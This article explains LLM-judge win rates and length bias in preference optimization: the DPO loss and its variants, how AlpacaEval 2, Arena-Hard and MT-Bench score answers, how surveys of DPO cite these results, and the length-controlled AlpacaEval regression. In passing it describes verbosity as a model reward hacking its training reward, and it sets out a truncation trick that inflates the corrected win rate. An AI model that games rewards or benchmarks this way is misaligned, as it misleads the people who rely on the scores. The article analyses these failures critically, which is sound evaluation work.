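# LLM-judge win rates and length bias as evidence in surveys of preference optimization

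## How an LLM judge turns answers into a win rate

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better, and the training makes the model produce more answers like the better ones. This step comes late in a model's development and starts from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which the developer has already trained on example answers. Researchers have published many preference optimization methods since 2023, and surveys of the field try to identify which work best.

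Most of the prompts that matter for a chat model have no single right answer, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that either picks the better of two answers or scores one answer at a time. A model's win rate is roughly the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed opponent. Judges can favour longer answers, and preference training often makes answers longer, so a method may rank higher partly because it produces longer answers. How much this distorts published rankings depends on what the training rewards and how the judge evaluates answers.

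### The DPO loss and its variants

Until 2023 the usual route had two stages. Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that this penalised problem has an exact solution, and that one can turn the solution around to write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The reward for an answer is then the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the SFT model, times a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the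 prompt term cancels. What remains is a single loss, the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y | x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y | x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $g(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer $y$. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, normally the SFT model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model must stay to the reference.

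Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The effect is strongest on pairs the model still ranks wrongly, and it weakens as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly. The loss has no term for length, so if the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, it doesn't separate their length from whatever else made them better.

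*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with being much simpler to implement than the older route and more stable in training. It is also easy to modify. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, set their own method beside the main alternatives:

- SimPO drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and asks the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin.
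- R-DPO adds a term for the difference in length, so that a pair whose preferred answer is the longer one pushes the model less.
- KTO does without pairs and learns from single answers marked good or bad.
- IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target, so that widening the gap further brings no gain.
- ORPO also drops the reference model, and adds to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one.

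Surveys call KTO, ORPO, SimPO and R-DPO variants of DPO, though the term fits KTO and ORPO only loosely. SimPO and R-DPO deliberately include answer length in the loss.

### One AlpacaEval 2 comparison, step by step

Many of the win rates in this literature come from AlpacaEval 2. It has 805 instructions, each with a baseline answer written by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023. The model under test answers the same instructions. For each instruction, the software puts the two answers in a prompt in random order, because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position, and sends the prompt to the judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo.

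The judge replies with a single token that names the better answer. The software does not simply record a win or a loss. It reads off the probability that the judge gave to each of the two possible replies, and if the judge put 0.7 on the tested model's answer, the tested model earns 0.7 for that instruction. The win rate is the mean of these numbers over the 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

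$$\text{winrate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to instruction $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping model and baseline turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%.

The win rate therefore depends on both how often the judge prefers a model and the judge's confidence in each preference. A model with a win rate of 20% could have won 161 of the 805 comparisons, or it could have lost all of them with a 20% preference probability each time.

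According to its documentation, EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, still uses the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo as AlpacaEval's default judge and GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. The same documentation lists the length-controlled win rate as unsupported. That measure estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Anyone who runs AlpacaEval through EvalScope therefore gets only the raw win rate.

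### MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena

Papers on DPO variants usually report two other benchmarks alongside AlpacaEval 2. Both use a judge, but they produce different kinds of numbers.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions from five existing datasets | 500 hard, mostly technical prompts from real users | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories |
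| Baseline answers | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314, an older GPT-4 | none |
| Judge, as published | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Judge's output | probability of preferring the tested answer | preference on a five-point scale | score out of 10 for each turn |
| Result | raw and length-controlled win rate | win rate | average score |

MT-Bench is the oldest of the three. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, maths and coding, and a follow-up to each question. The judge scores one model's answers at a time, without comparing them to another model's, and the MT-Bench result is the average of the 160 scores. These scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. Meng and colleagues reported that one of their SFT models scored 6.3 with GPT-4 as the judge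 and 4.8 with GPT-4 Turbo.

Arena-Hard was designed to use prompts that separate models more clearly. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 user prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution, then rates how strongly it prefers one model's answer over the other's. It does this twice, once with the answers in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley-Terry model converts these judgments into a win rate, with an optional "style control" that adjusts for length and formatting.

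The benchmarks differ considerably in how well they distinguish models. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of pairs with confidence, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard, but its lead over MT-Bench is too large for that to matter much. DPO variants trained from the same SFT model are closer in quality than leading chatbots are, so a difference of 0.1 points on MT-Bench is weak evidence that one variant is better than another.

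Chatbot Arena uses human votes instead of an LLM judge. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site converts the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month in 2023. The site took the name Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. Researchers often treat its ranking as the human standard for LLM judges, though Dubois and colleagues call it only a "silver standard" because internet users may vote on surface features too.

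### Why judges replaced human raters

The most obvious reason to use an LLM judge is cost. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and took about ten hours of work, while the GPT-4 judge in the benchmark's first version took 24 minutes and cost $13.60. Meng and colleagues compared 40 models, with nine methods and an SFT model in each of four training setups. At those rates, judging all 40 on the benchmark's 805 instructions would cost about $9,700 with crowd workers and $440 with the GPT-4 judge.

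The LLM judgments also seemed to be good. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. AlpacaEval's results were similar. Its first GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human raters on 69.2% of comparisons, and a single human matched the majority of the others on 65.7%.

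But according to the same documentation, people and judges err in different ways. Individual crowd workers depart from the majority about a third of the time, and these differences average out with enough votes. The GPT-4 judge departs from its own usual verdict only 14.6% of the time, but that usual verdict differs from people's usual verdict on 28.4% of comparisons, a figure described there as probably too high. Repeating the question does not remove that disagreement.

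Agreement also depends on how close the models are in strength. In the MT-Bench data, it rose from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and comparisons among DPO variants fall mostly at the lower end. A judge that is right 70% of the time can still rank methods well over 805 instructions, provided its mistakes are unrelated to any difference between the methods. Length is the most obvious difference that could be related to those mistakes.

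### The first measurements of length bias

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their content merits. It is hard to measure because longer answers often do contain more.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds no information. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two. The test was small and the padding was crude, but the results left the impression that a strong enough judge would mostly avoid length bias.

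Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked at ordinary answers instead. They had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare them in pairs. Once the difference in word count was large, GPT-4 nearly always chose the longer answer. The longer posts may simply have been better, as Saito and colleagues admit, so they turned to a public dataset of human choices between pairs of conversations, HH-RLHF, and asked where GPT-4 departed from the human choice. Their bias score is

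$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose the longer})$$

A score of zero means that the judge disagrees with people equally often whether they picked the shorter or the longer answer, and a positive score means that it favors longer answers. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. So although GPT-4 had almost passed the padding test, it disagreed with people far more often when they had picked the shorter answer.

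These scores probably overstate the bias. HH-RLHF records one person's choice per pair, and its raters tended to choose the longer answer, so a vote for the shorter one is more likely to be one that most people would disagree with. Suppose the majority would prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs, and a single rater matches the majority three times in four. A judge that always sided with the majority would still score about 0.23, despite having no preference for length beyond theirs. GPT-4's score of 0.328 is evidence of length bias, but the bias may be a good deal smaller than the score suggests.

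### People, judges and trained models

There is fairly good evidence that people, or at least paid raters, prefer longer answers. In the AlpacaEval data, crowd workers chose the longer of two answers 64% of the time when the lengths differed noticeably. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches the human majority on 62.2% of comparisons, only 3.5 points below a human rater. The benchmark's developers suspect that this reflects how they collected the ratings more than what people want, since their crowd workers also tended to put style ahead of factual accuracy.

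On the measure just given, the first AlpacaEval judge chose the longer answer 68% of the time, only slightly more often than people did (64%). The larger concern is that someone can exploit this preference to raise a win rate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Still, changing one sentence in the prompt moved the same model's win rate by 41 points, while the best and worst methods in either of Meng and colleagues' two Mistral setups are less than 15 points apart in raw win rate. The preference also varies by judge, with most of the five in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favouring longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 favouring concise ones.

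Counting words can settle whether trained models write longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues corrected the AlpacaEval leaderboard for length, the models that dropped furthest were open ones trained on preferences. One, a Mistral model trained with KTO, wrote answers about 80% longer than those of Claude 3 Opus. This fits the suspicion that developers had been tuning their models to score well with the judge, but it does not prove it, because training on preference data in which people chose the longer answers could also lengthen a model's output, with no judge involved.

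A judge's length bias distorts a ranking of methods most when their answers differ in length. If two DPO variants write equally long answers, the bias helps both about equally and should not change their order. If one variant's answers are 50% longer, a reader cannot tell from the raw win rate alone whether the judge preferred their content or their length.

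## What the surveys' claims about methods rest on

Readers who use a survey to choose a preference optimization method rarely see a win rate. A typical entry names a method, explains what it changes in the loss, and briefly describes how well it works, citing the paper that proposed it. If that paper relied on an LLM judge, the judge's preference for long answers may have contributed to the favorable description, and the survey's reader has no way to notice. How much this matters depends on whether the survey includes its own tests and how much detail it gives about tests run by others.

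### Which surveys test the methods they describe

Two surveys are titled *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The one by Shunyu Liu and colleagues appeared in March 2025. The one by Wenyi Xiao and colleagues first appeared in 2024, and its current version covers work up to September 2025.

Liu and colleagues list 15 benchmarks for DPO research. Nine use accuracy and one uses the share of attacks that draw out harmful answers. The other five use win rates: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, and two tests drawn from preference datasets, Reddit TL;DR for summaries and Anthropic-HH for helpful and harmless dialogue. For these five, the list gives only the words "Win Rate", without specifying who or what did the judging, whose answers served as the opponent, or whether anyone corrected for length. The MT-Bench entry is puzzling because papers on DPO variants normally report that benchmark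 as an average score out of 10. The entry gives a size of 3,300 and describes the data as human pairs, so it probably refers to the human votes that Zheng and colleagues collected rather than the benchmark's 80 questions.

Liu and colleagues also compared nine methods themselves, on six tests scored by exact match rather than by a judge, so a judge's length bias cannot have affected the results. But their survey describes many times as many methods, and for the others readers depend on the cited papers.

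Xiao and colleagues ran no experiments. They organize the field by research question, such as what happens when DPO does without a separate reward model, and their table of datasets includes four evaluation benchmarks. One is Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The other three, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and VL-RewardBench, test how well a model tells good answers from bad ones. RewardBench 2, for instance, sets one good answer against three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Such tests make sense for DPO because the trained model's own probabilities imply a reward for any answer. The table omits AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, although they provide much of the evidence for the variants in the survey.

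Three broader surveys also describe methods without testing them. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, divides the subject into model, data, feedback and algorithm. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), by Winata, Zhao and colleagues, covers three kinds of model. *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025), by Tie, covers everything done to a model after pretraining. It discusses DPO in part of one chapter and has separate chapters on datasets and applications, but none on evaluation.

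Survey authors criticize one another mostly over classification. Liu and colleagues object that earlier surveys cover DPO too briefly, that Gao's and Winata's groups use categories that are too coarse, and that the categories in a 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues overlap. They do not ask whether the results those surveys report came from reliable tests.

### Long answers as a fault of the model

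Liu and colleagues have a section on "length bias", but they mean something different from a judge's preference for long answers. They use the term for the tendency of a model's answers to become too long during DPO training, and they class it as a property of the trained model. They then sort the remedies into three groups:

- Length regularization adds a penalty for length to the loss, as R-DPO does.
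- Length normalization scores an answer in a way that does not depend on how long it is, as SimPO does with its average per token. LD-DPO is a more elaborate case. It splits the longer answer of a pair at the point where the shorter one ends, and gives the surplus part less weight.
- Sampling methods change what the model trains on or which tokens count. SamPO samples tokens so that the preferred and rejected answers contribute more evenly to the loss. LIFT adds explicit length limits to the prompts, and treats an answer that breaks its limit as the worse one even if it was originally preferred.

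Xiao and colleagues classify the same problem as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. This comes closer to the difficulty with judges, because it treats length as a shortcut to a high score. But the score they mean is the reward DPO learns during training. Neither group, in discussing length, considers that the judge scoring the finished model may also favor long answers.

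That omission affects how readers should interpret the remedies. Suppose a length penalty works and a model's answers become a third shorter with no loss of content. A judge biased toward longer answers would then lower the model's raw win rate, and the penalty would seem to have made the model worse. A variant that lengthened answers without improving them would seem better. A survey can describe both methods correctly and still mislead readers about which works better.

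R-DPO also shows how little checking a formula may get on its way into a survey. Winata and colleagues, who call the method LR-DPO, begin with the older two-stage objective and subtract a charge $\alpha$ for each unit of an answer's length $|y|$, so that training maximizes $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. One can solve this in the same way as for DPO. With $g(y)$ again standing for the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become, the difference between the two rewards is

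$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$$

The length term in the R-DPO loss has a plus sign. When the preferred answer is the longer one, its length already accounts for part of the preference, and the model has less to learn from the pair. The surveys by Winata et al. and Xiao et al. both print the loss with a minus sign there. With a positive $\alpha$, their version would push the model harder on pairs whose preferred answer is longer, which would encourage the verbosity that R-DPO was designed to reduce. The error does not affect anyone who uses working code, but it suggests that a method's formula can appear in a survey without anyone there having derived or run it.

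### The warnings about judges

Two of the five surveys warn readers about LLM judges. Gao and colleagues report that these judges favour answers that are verbose, in a certain position or from models similar to themselves, and that they are weak at judging mathematics and reasoning. They also mention LLMBar, a test of judges with a deliberately misleading section on which every model, including GPT-4, did poorly without extra help. They consider it misleading as well to compare an open-ended answer with a single reference, so they do not recommend going back to fixed reference answers. They would prefer human assessment, but accept LLM judges because human assessors are expensive and have biases of their own.

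The warning from Winata and colleagues is more useful for comparing methods because it is about the methods themselves. They write that "the comparative performance of different methods remains unclear", and they first blame unfair comparisons. Preference training is sensitive to its settings, and trying many settings is costly, so researchers who propose a new method may compare it with a poorly tuned old one. Winata and colleagues then add that GPT-4 may favour answers from its own family of models and that judges may prefer longer text. They call for a common benchmark for preference optimization methods.

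Both warnings come chapters after the passages on individual methods, which do not mention them. In the passage on R-DPO, for example, Winata and colleagues write that the method can effectively improve a model's quality by dealing with verbosity. Someone who reads only that passage will not learn that Winata and colleagues consider the relative merits of such methods unclear.

Both groups also make mistakes about AlpacaEval that could mislead readers about who judged the answers behind a win rate. Gao and colleagues correctly describe GPT-4 as the judge, but a few sentences later they write that the judges are human. Winata and colleagues write that GPT-4 Turbo replaced an older model, text-davinci-003, as the judge in AlpacaEval 2, but text-davinci-003 had supplied the baseline answers, and GPT-4 was already the judge in the first version.

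### Ten claims and the evidence given for them

The ten claims below come from four of the surveys, and each claim credits a method with an improvement or compares two approaches. They are a hand-picked sample weighted towards length and reference models, so the proportions are weak evidence about surveys in general.

| Survey | Claim | Evidence given with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Adding SimPO's length normalization to DPO (LN-DPO) improves quality and reduces verbosity | none |
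| Liu and colleagues | SamPO reduces length bias in training | none |
| Liu and colleagues | DPO with a reference model beats two versions without one | the versions compared, but no measure |
| Liu and colleagues | A lower DPO loss does not always mean a better model | win rate |
| Winata and colleagues | R-DPO improves quality by addressing verbosity | none |
| Winata and colleagues | SimPO matches or beats DPO | none; they write that it "is claimed to" |
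| Winata and colleagues | RainbowPO, which combines parts of several variants, performs best | the model and the task, but no measure |
| Xiao and colleagues | LIFT makes models better at keeping to length limits without harming general abilities | none |
| Xiao and colleagues | DPO's implicit reward generalizes worse than a separate reward model | accuracy, 3% lower on average in five unfamiliar settings |
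| Gao and colleagues | Learning from ranked lists of answers improves a model trained on a stronger model's output | none |

Only two of the ten claims come with a measure. Liu and colleagues warn that a falling loss can be misleading and use win rate as the measure of "true performance", which shows how readily the field accepts win rates as the final test. The other measure is how often a reward picks the right answer, which doesn't involve an LLM judge scoring a finished model.

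The wording of a claim can also depend on whose method it is. Winata and colleagues write that SimPO's gains are claimed, but that RainbowPO's developers "show" theirs. RainbowPO is the survey authors' own method.

The surveys' claim about SamPO rests on three kinds of evidence from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). The paper tests models trained on Anthropic-HH and on the TL;DR summaries by having GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the SFT model, using 256 prompts from each dataset's evaluation data. It tests other models, trained on the smaller UltraFeedback dataset, with the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 and with five exact-match tests, which cover mathematics, instruction following, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness.

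These results are not equally reliable. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is wide enough to hide the difference between two similar variants. The AlpacaEval 2 result uses more prompts and corrects for length, but its reliability depends on how good that correction is. The five exact-match tests avoid judge bias because they use no judge, though they measure knowledge and reasoning more than the quality of ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues summarize all these results by saying only that SamPO reduces length bias. That may well be true, since anyone can check that answers have become shorter by counting tokens. It is harder to tell whether the shorter answers are as good, and readers have to go to the paper for evidence on that.

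The judge's bias toward longer answers can strengthen the evidence for a method that shortens them. If such a method still has the higher raw win rate, the gain is unlikely to come from length. A gain that appears only after correcting for length is less certain. The evidence for SimPO comes mainly from LLM judges, as Meng and colleagues compared it with DPO chiefly on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

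When a survey leaves out the measures behind its claims, readers also cannot settle contradictions. Tie credits DPO with making preference training more robust, while Xiao and colleagues write that DPO is highly sensitive to noisy data and performs poorly on unfamiliar prompts. Xiao and colleagues also appear to contradict themselves. They first state that DPO trained on a fixed dataset does worse than methods that generate new answers during training, such as PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used in the older route. Later they report that the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen2, two families of open models, found DPO better than PPO at instruction following and safety. Both statements could be correct if the models, data and tests differed, but the survey gives too little detail for a reader to check.

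Researchers also disagree about whether preference optimization needs a reference model. SimPO and ORPO drop it to save memory, and their papers report better results than DPO. Other researchers, whose work both DPO surveys cite, found that a reference model is important and that training can go badly wrong without its restraint. Xiao and colleagues present these as two lines of research without judging between them. To choose, a reader would need to see methods with and without a reference model tuned with equal care and scored on the same test.

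### What method papers report

The surveys' claims about methods are only as reliable as the papers they draw on. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) wrote that many recent post-training papers evaluate "primarily or exclusively" with LLM-judge benchmarks. They supported "many" with examples rather than a count, pointing to four papers, including SimPO's, whose abstracts promise gains such as better instruction following, better reasoning or less harm. They then tested whether judges' preferences track such gains. They also observed that researchers did not yet routinely try several judges, probably because of the cost.

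*Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (November 2024) relies primarily on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Its developers had limited access to GPT-4, so they used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, as the judge. They instructed it not to let the length of the answers influence its judgments, but the instruction doesn't prove that length had no influence. A different judge might also have ranked the same answers differently.

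Two method papers from autumn 2025 suggest that practice has changed only in part. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) evaluates alignment on the three usual benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. It reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, so readers can see how much the correction matters. However, it replaces the judge on all three benchmarks with versions of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and the baseline answers on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o's. Other recent papers reportedly do the same. A win rate against GPT-4o's answers is not comparable with one against GPT-4 Turbo's, even though both appear under the name AlpacaEval 2. The paper lists the AlpacaEval judge only as the "latest" GPT-4o, which can mean different models at different times, so nobody can be sure of repeating the test exactly.

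*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) is more cautious. It states that judges tend to favour longer outputs regardless of quality, and it reports length-controlled win rates averaged over two judges. Beside each win rate it gives the model's accuracy on LM Harness, a collection of standard tests, so readers can see whether a gain with the judges came with a loss of general ability. For Llama-3-8B, the paper's method, MMPO, reached a win rate of 63.4%, and the best DPO run reached 64.5%. The paper calls this competitive, which is fair, since a gap of 1.1 points over 805 questions could easily be due to chance.

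Their procedure still has a weakness that correcting for length does not fix. They trained with several values of $\beta$, which controls how far a model may move from its starting point, and picked the run with the highest win rate. When researchers choose a run by its test score, that score tends to overstate how well the run would do on new questions. The effect grows with the number of runs, so a method that gets more tuning than the methods it is compared with has an advantage. Winata and colleagues made a similar complaint about poorly tuned baselines.

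The opponents differ as well. MMPO's 63.4% is a win rate against the instruction-tuned model that its developers started from, not against GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. SamPO's developers used the SFT model as the opponent in their smaller tests. A single table of the win rates from these papers would mix results from different judges and different opponents, so its ranking of the methods would mean very little. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that LLM judges were still central to some new work in late 2025 and that correcting for length had not made the results comparable.

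### Classifying methods without ranking them

Survey authors can reply that they never set out to rank methods. A taxonomy explains how methods differ, and the choice of judge hardly matters for that. SimPO needs no reference model, however GPT-4 Turbo rates its answers, and KTO can learn from single answers even if its win rates are inflated. A reader who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings needs to know that KTO exists more than how it ranks. Survey authors also have reason not to compile a ranking when comparable win rates are lacking.

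Gao and colleagues have the strongest claim to this defence, because they note that the variants may perform inconsistently across models and tasks, and they leave the question of which works best in which setting to future work. Winata and colleagues can also make it, because they state plainly that the methods' relative effectiveness is unclear.

It fits the two surveys of DPO less well, because they also give advice, which involves claims about performance and needs evidence to support them. Liu and colleagues promise "practical guidance for practitioners" and ran a comparison to support it, but the comparison left out most of the methods they describe. Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO for well-defined tasks and limited budgets, and the older approach for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. They also rate generalization as "strong" for the older approach and "weak" for DPO, with one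 citation for each rating.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate should be the central measure in preference learning, and offers a proof that it is the only evaluation grounded in the distribution that preference data come from. The reasoning is that such data record only which of two answers someone preferred, so a faithful measure must be based on how often one model's answers would be preferred to another's. An average score out of 10, by comparison, adds a scale that the data do not contain.

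This is a good argument for comparing answers in pairs, but it doesn't establish who should compare them. The proof is about the preferences that produced the data. If those came from people and GPT-4 Turbo decides the win rate, the proof doesn't protect against the judge's length bias. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, a common training set for DPO variants, GPT-4 rated the answers. A model trained on that set learns GPT-4's preferences, including any preference for longer answers, and a win rate decided by the closely related GPT-4 Turbo measures how well it learned them. A high win rate is then reasonable evidence that the optimization worked, but much weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers.

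## Length-controlled AlpacaEval: correcting a win rate by regression

Papers that report that a method still wins after controlling for length usually rely on a statistical correction that Dubois and colleagues published in April 2024. It estimates what a model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction uses the existing answers and judgments, so anyone can apply it to old results. AlpacaEval now reports this length-controlled (LC) win rate by default, alongside the raw rate.

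AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because their human raters also favored longer answers, as the judge did. They changed their minds after AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, where model developers could exploit a fixed judge in ways that would probably not work on people.

### The regression

A model can influence the judge directly, through the quality of its answers, or indirectly, through their length. Statisticians call a variable like length a mediator, and they have standard methods for estimating the effect that remains when the mediator is held fixed. Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers the tested model's answer $z_m$ to the baseline answer $z_b$ on instruction $x$:

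$$q = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}\big(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)\big)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. If the three terms add up to zero, the predicted probability is 50%.

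The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline after accounting for the other two terms. The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of that difference, then applies tanh. This function is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1, so a few hundred extra characters matter when the answers are of similar length and hardly matter when one is already far longer. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much length matters for the tested model.

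In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ is how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. For example, a baseline that is especially good at coding is harder to beat on coding instructions. Accounting for instruction difficulty makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions with a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, fixing $\psi_m - \psi_b$ at one. They then hold those difficulties fixed and fit only three numbers, $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$, for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores. They acknowledge that re-estimating the difficulties as models are added would be more accurate, but they did not think it worth constantly updating the leaderboard.

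To get the LC win rate, they set the length term to zero and average what is left over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate, with the same symmetry between model and baseline.

Each model has its own length coefficient, $\phi$, which is estimated from variation among that model's answers, not by comparing wordy models with concise ones. $\phi$ is positive if the judge favours the model more on instructions where its answer is long relative to the baseline's.

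### A worked example

In an invented example, two equally good models answer an instruction that favours neither, so the model and instruction terms are both zero. The length coefficient is 0.8, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.61, and σ(0.61) gives a 65% chance that the judge prefers the longer answer. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to σ(0), or 50%.

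If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the probability before correction would rise only to 68%, compared with 83% without tanh. With this coefficient, length alone cannot raise this probability above 69%.

Now suppose the tested model really is better, with a model term of 0.5. The judge would then prefer its longer answer 75% of the time, and the correction would lower this to 62%. The corrected win rate keeps the part of the lead that the regression attributes to the model itself. The main dispute is whether that part is the same as quality.

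### Deliberate truncation

A developer who knows the formula could try to exploit it by cutting nearly every answer to a few characters and leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. Because the model then loses when its answer is short and wins when the lengths match, a regression fitted to these results attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

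When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction turned a raw win rate of 3.7% into an LC rate of 25.9%. They therefore added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to the length term. This reduced the LC rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. They report that the penalty made no noticeable difference for models whose answers had not been tampered with.

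The attack is easy to detect, since anyone who reads the answers would see that they are cut off. But it shows that the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality when a model's short answers are also its bad ones. The same problem can arise without cheating, when a model's longer answers happen to be its better ones.

### Effects on the leaderboard

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether changing the prompt could still change the score. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or wordy had changed its raw win rate by 41 points, but its length-controlled win rate went only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the models they tested, length control reduced the spread in scores relative to the average from about 25% to 10%.

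The correction narrowed the gap less for other models. The gap between brief and wordy answers fell from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. GPT-3.5's gap grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 points, although it shrank relative to the model's higher LC score. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model told to be concise may leave out things the user needs.

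The correction also rearranged the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
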